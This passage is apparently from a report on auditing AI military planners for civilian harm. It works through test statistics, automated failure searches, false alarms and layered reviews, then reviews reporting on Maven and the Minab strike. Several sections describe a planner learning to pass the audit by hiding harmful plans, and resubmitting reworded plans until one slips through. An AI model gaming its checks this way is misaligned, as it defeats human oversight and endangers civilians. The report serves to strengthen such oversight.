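| | Encirclement available | Encirclement ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| No demand for speed | 0 | 2 |
| Headquarters demands a quick result | 1 | 19 |

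An auditor who changed one condition at a time would see rates of 1 and 2 per cent and miss the combination that produces 19 per cent. Real crises tend to combine such conditions, because commanders are most likely to demand speed when other plans have failed.

### Unclear labels and long runs

An auditor can test how a planner handles uncertainty about a target by changing the label on one building. The first version of the scenario labels it a barracks. Later versions lower the probability that it is a barracks from 0.9 to 0.7 and then 0.5, and the last version has no label. Because the law presumes protection in case of doubt, attacks should stop well before the label disappears. If the planner attacks the unlabelled building as often as the barracks, it does not require evidence that a building is a military target before attacking it.

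Short runs can miss civilian strikes that happen later. In Drinkall's simulations, Gemini-2.5 made no civilian strikes in the first four turns of any run, so a four-turn test would have found none. Long runs take more computing time, but the auditor can save the simulation just before a first civilian strike and restart it many times from there. Changing one fact in each batch of restarts, such as whether the enemy has just bombed a city, can show what set off the attack. The share of restarts that end in a strike applies only to that moment in that run, so it shouldn't be included in the overall breach rate.

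Breach rates per run are also hard to compare when some runs involve more choices than others. Drinkall's six countries made 84 sets of choices in each run. If each set had an independent 1 per cent chance of including a civilian strike, 57 per cent of runs would contain at least one. A single planner with the same 1 per cent chance, making ten sets of choices per run, would have a breach rate of about 10 per cent. An auditor should therefore report the rate per set of choices alongside the rate per run.

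### Searching for failures automatically

Five levels of pressure, four sets of options, five versions of a label and three effects of harm make 300 combinations. Running each one 300 times would take 90,000 simulations, and a realistic scenario has many more settings than these four. A search program can instead try combinations at random, then focus on variations of the ones where the planner came closest to harming civilians. One way to measure closeness is the gap in score between the planner's chosen plan and its best plan that uses harm as a means.

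Some of the failures the search finds will be due to chance. Suppose a planner has a 1 per cent chance of a breach in every scenario. A search that tries 1,000 scenarios once each will report about ten failures, even though those scenarios are no more likely than the others to cause a breach. Running each reported scenario another 50 times separates these chance failures from scenarios where breaches are common. A scenario with a true rate of 40 per cent should produce about 20 more breaches, while one with a rate of 1 per cent will usually produce none or one.

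A search can also exploit errors in the simulator, just as a planner can. It may find a scenario where closing the valve harms nobody because the modeller forgot to connect the hospital to the water main. Someone should read the failures before counting them, and the auditor should restrict the search to plausible situations.

The search program looks for failures, so the share of failures it finds is not an estimate of the breach rate. To estimate that rate, the auditor needs a separate set of scenarios drawn at random from the situations in which staff expect to use the planner. If the developers retrain the planner on the failures, the auditor needs new scenarios for the next test. Access to the list of failures should be restricted, because it describes ways to get the planner to attack civilians.

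### How many runs an audit needs

Testers can learn very little from a single run. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times and got the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent of the escalation prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

Thirty runs per model still leave a lot of uncertainty. Gemini-2.5's breach rate of 16.7 per cent (five of 30 runs) has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 6 to 35 per cent (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result). For LLaMA-3.1, with 20 of 30 runs, the interval is about 47 to 83 per cent. If two models had true rates of 17 and 33 per cent, an auditor would need about 105 runs of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The small number of runs may be why Drinkall couldn't distinguish Gemini-2.5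 from GPT-4o.

A clean record is easy to overrate. If the true breach rate is r and the runs are independent, the chance of no breaches in n runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that the result doesn't rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance equal to 0.05:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Runs without a breach | True breach rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
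| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A planner that harms no civilians in 30 runs might still do so in almost one run in ten. An auditor needs about 300 clean runs to support a claim that the rate is below 1 per cent. If the planner harms civilians in one run, the auditor needs about 475 runs in total to support the same claim. Before the test, a commander should decide which rate is acceptable. At 1 per cent, a staff that used the planner 1,000 times in similar situations would expect about ten plans that harm civilians.

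The auditor should also fix the number of runs in advance. A planner that commits a breach in 1 per cent of runs has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 runs without one. Someone who tested it in 20 batches of 300 would have a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one clean batch, and could report only that batch. The report should therefore include every run, including those that crashed or ended in a refusal.

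These calculations assume that each run is independent, which is false if many runs use the same scenario. A common correction divides the number of runs by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between the results of runs that share one. With 30 scenarios, ten runs of each and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 3.7. The 300 runs are then worth about 81, and if all of them are clean, the true rate could still be about 3.6 per cent. Jensen and colleagues deal with this by treating the scenario as the unit of analysis. With a fixed budget, an auditor who wants an overall rate should usually add scenarios before adding runs of the same ones.

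More runs reduce uncertainty only about the kinds of situation tested. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no current method can verify whether an advanced model's military decisions will lead to catastrophic escalation. The same limit applies to verifying whether its plans will harm civilians. If every scenario has a garrison that would leave after a week without water, 3,000 clean runs are little evidence of how the planner would act in a town where the garrison would leave only if the hospital lost its power.

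## Running the audit in live use

A red team can spend weeks testing a single planner, but a military staff in wartime may receive hundreds of plans a day and has to check each one before anyone acts on it. The auditor has to decide what to check first, how many false alarms the reviewers can handle, and how to find out what the checks miss.

### The order of the checks

Before the first live plan, the auditor tests the objective and red-teams each new version of the planner, and the commander approves the default, the limits on harm and the list of legal questions. Each plan then goes through seven steps.

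| Step | What it needs | Who decides | What goes into the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the data | Target records, their sources, recent images, maps of homes and services | Intelligence officer | Date of the last verification, who did it, any conflicting report |
| 2. Check distinction and forbidden actions | The plan and the status of every person and object it affects | Military lawyer | The rule applied to each target and the evidence for it |
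| 3. Run the means test | The planner's model, or a reader's notes on a plan in prose | Auditor, or a lawyer if the result is unclear | The run with the harm removed, and its result |
| 4. Estimate the side effects | Weapon effects, who is nearby at that hour, the written default | Casualty analyst | Expected deaths, a bad case, what the estimate leaves out |
| 5. Compare the remaining plans and judge proportionality | Every plan that passed steps 1 to 3, with its estimates | Commander, with legal advice | Each rejected alternative, and the reason for accepting each harm |
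| 6. Check again just before acting | Intelligence that arrived after step 1 | Officer in charge of the attack | What changed, and whether the attack went ahead |
| 7. Compare the result with the estimate | Reports from the ground, including from residents | Investigator outside the chain of command | Actual harm, the size of the error, what part AI played |

The data check comes first because every later step relies on it. A plan that fails step 2 or 3 goes back to the planner before anyone estimates casualties, and the commander sees it only as a rejected alternative. If new intelligence arrives at step 6, the plan returns to the earliest step that used the outdated fact.

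Each decision needs one named person responsible for it. If an analyst and a lawyer each assume the other has checked the date on a target record, neither will check it.

In the town example, the record for plan A (depot) might include these entries:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Rejected alternatives | Plan B (water) failed step 3, because the garrison stays if the residents are well. Plan C (encirclement) has a lower chance of success, 0.6 against 0.8. |
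| Casualty estimate | Four expected deaths, ten in a bad case. Excludes misses and passers-by. |
| Reason for accepting the deaths | Without the depot, the garrison runs out of ammunition this week. Plan C would avoid the deaths but leave the garrison armed for another 20 days. |
| Part played by AI | The planner proposed the target and the hour. An analyst estimated the deaths. |

A useful reason for a harm specifies the advantage gained, the less harmful option, and what would have been lost by choosing that option. A reason such as "military necessity" is useless because it could be given for any plan. If a blast would also break a water main, that harm needs a separate reason.

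A planner may discard thousands of plans, more than anyone could read. The staff can keep every plan that a person saw, every plan that failed step 2 or 3, and every plan that scored nearly as well as the chosen one. An investigator can then tell whether the commander had a less harmful option at the time.

### False alarms and review time

Suppose that 1 plan in 500 uses harm as a means. The audit flags 90 per cent of those plans and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. On a day with 1,000 plans, the average result is:

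| | Harm as a means | No harm as a means | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1.8 | 49.9 | 51.7 |
| Not flagged | 0.2 | 948.1 | 948.3 |
| All plans | 2 | 998 | 1,000 |

Only 1.8 of the 51.7 daily alerts, or about 3.5 per cent, flag plans that are actually harmful. At 20 minutes per alert, reviewing them takes about 17 staff hours a day, and the audit still misses one harmful plan every five days.

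This result arises because the 5 per cent false-alarm rate applies to 998 plans and the 90 per cent catch rate to only two. Reducing false alarms therefore helps reviewers far more than raising the catch rate does.

| Change to the example | Alerts a day | Share that are real | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 3.5% | 17 |
| Catch rate rises from 90 to 99% | 52 | 3.8% | 17 |
| False-alarm rate falls from 5 to 1% | 12 | 15% | 4 |
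| 1 plan in 20 uses harm as a means | 93 | 49% | 31 |

The last row shows the same audit applied to a planner that produces harmful plans much more often. Nearly half of the alerts in that case are real. To interpret an alert, staff therefore need both the audit's accuracy and an estimate of how often the planner produces harmful plans.

Reviewers who see about 28 false alarms for every real alert will probably begin dismissing alerts quickly. If they wrongly dismiss one real alert in three, the process catches only 60 per cent of harmful plans, even though the software flags 90 per cent.

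### Adding a second check

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent of the first's. The staff can review only the plans that both checks flag, or every plan that either one flags.

| Rule for sending a plan to review | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are real | Hours of review | Harmful plans missed in 100 days |
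|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check flags it | 1.80 | 49.9 | 3.5% | 17 | 20 |
| Both independent checks flag it | 1.62 | 2.5 | 39% | 1.4 | 38 |
| Either independent check flags it | 1.98 | 97.3 | 2.0% | 33 | 2 |
| Both checks flag it, but they share a model | 1.71 | 29.9 | 5.4% | 11 | 29 |

Requiring both flags cuts the review from 17 hours to less than an hour and a half, but nearly doubles the number of missed plans. A compromise is to spend the full 20 minutes on plans with two flags and five minutes on plans with one, which takes about nine hours a day. Only two harmful plans in 100 days would escape both checks, although the short reviews would miss some more.

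The last row assumes that the second check repeats 60 per cent of the first one's false alarms and confirms 95 per cent of its real alerts. This could easily happen if both checks use the same map of the town. Suppose the map doesn't connect the pumping station to any homes. A simulator that runs the means test on this map will pass plan B, and so will a language model that reads the plan alongside the same map.

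If two checks miss harmful plans because of gaps in the same map, multiplying their error rates underestimates how many plans will get past both. Two independent checks that each miss 10 per cent of harmful plans would let only 1 per cent past both. But if half of each check's misses come from gaps in the shared map, at least 5 per cent will get past both.

The second check should use different data from the first, such as a utility map from another agency, and preferably a different method. The people who run it shouldn't see the first result. Even then, the auditor should measure how often both checks miss the same plans instead of assuming their errors are independent.

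### Measuring the audit's own errors

Reviewers look at every alert, so false alarms are fairly easy to count, but misses are harder to find. In the example, the 948 plans left unflagged each day include a harmful one only once every five days, so someone who read 20 of them a day would need about eight months, on average, to find one.

A quicker method is to plant test plans that the auditor already knows should or shouldn't be flagged. For each plan that uses harm as a means, the auditor can write a close match that doesn't. For example, one plan might close a valve to deprive a town of water, while its match closes the valve so that engineers can mend a pipe. A check that flags both plans in every pair is probably reacting to wording they share, such as "valve".

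If the audit flags 90 of 100 planted harmful plans, its true catch rate for plans of that kind is probably between 82 and 95 per cent. That range doesn't apply to other kinds of plan, so the planted set should also include plans that cut power to a hospital or move residents out of their homes. For each missed plan, the auditor should record whether the software or a reviewer missed it, because the remedies differ.

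Planting too many harmful plans distorts the test. If the auditor adds ten a day and the software flags nine, the share of alerts that involve a harmful plan rises from 3.5 to 18 per cent. Reviewers who find a harmful plan in every sixth alert may pay more attention than those who find one in every 29th, so the test could overstate how well they normally perform. Planting one plan a day has much less effect, but planting 100 then takes more than three months.

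A planted plan must never lead to an attack. One person outside the review team should hold the list of planted plans, and the software should remove those plans before step 5, whatever the reviewers decide. It is safer still to run the test in a copy of the queue not connected to the system that issues orders.

### Planners that learn to pass

Developers may want to improve the planner by penalising every plan the audit flags. The planner can avoid the penalty by no longer using harm as a means, or by using harm in ways the audit doesn't detect. Both changes can produce the same number of alerts, so the alert count may not show which one occurred.

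| | Harmful plans a day | Audit's catch rate | Real alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |
| After training, if the planner is safer | 0.2 | 90% | 0.18 |
| After training, if it has learned to pass | 2 | 9% | 0.18 |

Planted plans may not show whether a new planner has learned to pass the audit. People wrote them to resemble older harmful plans, so the audit may still catch 90 per cent of them while missing the new planner's harmful plans. The auditor should keep at least one check that the developers never see or use in training. People should also read a random sample of the new planner's plans. If it has learned to pass, they will find about one harmful plan in every 500, and reading 500 plans at 20 minutes each takes roughly 170 hours.

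The same problem can arise without any training. Suppose a planner keeps rewriting and resubmitting a harmful plan, and each version has an independent 10 per cent chance of passing. The chance that at least one of ten versions passes is 65 per cent. Real versions resemble each other, so the true figure would probably be lower. The software should still limit resubmissions and show the reviewer all earlier versions. Staff officers who reword a plan until it passes create the same risk.

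### Maven and Claude in the Iran war

The US military already uses AI to prepare strikes at a speed that makes careful review difficult. Its main system for this, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Maven also classifies targets and recommends weapons. It uses Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets by strategic importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. On the first day of the 2026 war, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets.

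A justification that Claude drafts from Maven's own target records wouldn't be an independent check. If a record wrongly lists a site as military, the justification is likely to repeat the mistake in legal language.

Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* quotes Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, as saying that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 people six months, whereas in the Iran war one person using the company's software planned twice as many in two weeks. At 12 hours a day, that person would have had about five minutes for each target. Palantir sells the software, so Sankar has a reason to exaggerate, but even a quarter of that speed would leave only 20 minutes to prepare and check each target.

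On 28 February, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) puts the toll at more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, a lower figure than Iranian state media gave. It relies on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation.

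The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017, new walls and entrances separated it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the school as a Guard facility when staff loaded it into Maven, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

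The officials told the Los Angeles Times that some staff at Central Command, which ran the attack, had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The officials couldn't explain why the staff expected this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a feature that rereads the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work said the feature had already found some anomalies.

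AI's part in the error remains unresolved. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials who blame the people who built the target lists and missed the changes in the images. He argues that AI would have been less likely to make this mistake, because an internet search could have revealed the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting doesn't establish that AI independently decided to attack the school. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026).

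These accounts agree that the target record was out of date but differ on whether the software made people less careful. The later account probably deserves more weight because the officials in it took part in the investigation, while Albergotti's sources spoke in March, the month it began. But nobody outside the government can check the later account yet. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior Pentagon officials intended to withhold the findings until after the elections at the earliest.

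### Early use of Maven in Somalia

Supporters of AI targeting argue that it protects civilians by making strikes more accurate. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, tested this claim on American strikes in Somalia, where an early version of Maven arrived in December 2017. The study compares the two years before that date with the two years after. The Intercept published it with Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the main figures, which can be used to calculate deaths per strike.

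| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes with civilian casualties rose so little that the change could easily be due to chance.

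The figures don't show that Maven caused either change. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders there no longer needed near certainty that a strike would spare civilians, and officers lower down the chain of command could approve one. The study acknowledges these looser rules and notes that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders can't compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules. They could if the military recorded and disclosed the part AI played in each attack, as in step 7.

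The death counts are uncertain too. Airwars' archived page *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, based on reports that Airwars graded as fair or that US forces confirmed. US forces confirmed only five. The study's two minimums total 104 for just four years, more than the page's minimum of 91 for the whole campaign, so the study must have used a different standard or newer reports.

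Palantir told Airwars and the Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. Bot Mutiny found no reply from the Pentagon in the article. The study found no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia, but with these data the study could hardly have detected a modest improvement.

### What the audit would have caught

Evidence about individual strikes is more useful for judging an audit. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), Airwars' version of the same study, describes a 2019 attack near the Syrian village of Barisha, during the raid on the Islamic State's leader. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim.

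In April 2018, a drone strike in Somalia killed 22-year-old Luul Dahir Mohamed and her four-year-old daughter. According to The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023), the Americans watching the video had mistaken the two for one adult man. Maven had already reached Somalia by then, but the account doesn't mention AI.

A second attack on the first day of the Iran war scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes in Lamerd, killing 22 people. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that both this attack and the one on the school were indiscriminate, which is a war crime.

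| Case | What went wrong, on the public evidence | Sign of harm as a means | Steps that might have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| School in Minab | Outdated target record | None | 1 |
| Homes and sports complex in Lamerd | Weapon with effects over a wide area | None, but nobody has published the plan | 2, 4 and 5 |
| Vehicle in Barisha | Possible misidentification, which the US military disputes | None | 1 and 6 |
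| Pickup truck in Somalia | Staff mistook a woman and child for a man | None | 1 and 6 |
| Other deaths in Somalia after 2017 | Unknown mixture of errors and accepted harm | Unknown | Depends on the strike |

An audit that looked only for deliberate harm would probably have passed the attack on the school, because the target database listed the school as a military site. The data check had a much better chance of catching the error, since under a rule requiring a recent image of every target, someone would have looked at the playground. In Barisha, the commander had little time, so the realistic safeguard was a rule that a software alert doesn't establish that a vehicle is hostile.

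Some of the deaths in Somalia may have been incidental harm that commanders foresaw and accepted under the looser rules. Step 5 would have recorded their reasons but might not have changed their decisions. Airwars describes similar uncertainty in Iraq, where Central Command's chief technology officer said Maven had helped identify the targets of a set of strikes. The military later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The public evidence doesn't show whether his death was an error or an accepted risk.

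None of this shows that deliberate harm is rare in AI-generated plans. Armed forces publish very few of these plans, and investigations usually start with deaths from an attack, not with plans that staff rejected.

### Duties of review in late 2026

The main legal duties still come from Additional Protocol I and customary law, which require attackers to verify targets and take precautions whatever software they use. The UN mission applied this standard to the school and concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". The mission's report isn't binding, but courts could use it as evidence.

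American policy provides less review than it did a few years ago. After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021, the Biden administration built up teams to prevent civilian harm. The teams mapped the civilians around a target and suggested less risky ways to attack it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later dismantled most of them, and the Los Angeles Times reports that their staff was cut by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. The teams' reviews had become routine but were never mandatory, and no team member looked at the Minab site before the strike. The officials couldn't say whether a review would have prevented it.

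Congress has focused on disclosure after attacks. In October, a House defence bill would have required the Pentagon to give the armed services committee its final report on Minab within 30 days of completing it. A Senate draft would also have forced the release of other investigations into civilian harm. Negotiators were still working on a joint text. As The Straits Times describes them, neither provision would require anyone to check a plan before an attack. The Pentagon has decided to make Maven a permanent programme across the armed forces.

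The November talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons left it to a group of government experts to recommend whether the planned instrument on autonomous weapons should be binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a treaty. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. According to Anews, the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and reminded governments that 163 states had voted at the UN the month before to call for negotiations.

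Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) defines the weapons under discussion as systems that can select and engage targets without human intervention. Maven identifies targets but leaves the attack to people, so the Intercept expects it to fall outside any new rules. If so, a staff officer with five minutes to approve a target that Maven recommended would be bound only by the general duty to take precautions and any review their own armed forces require.
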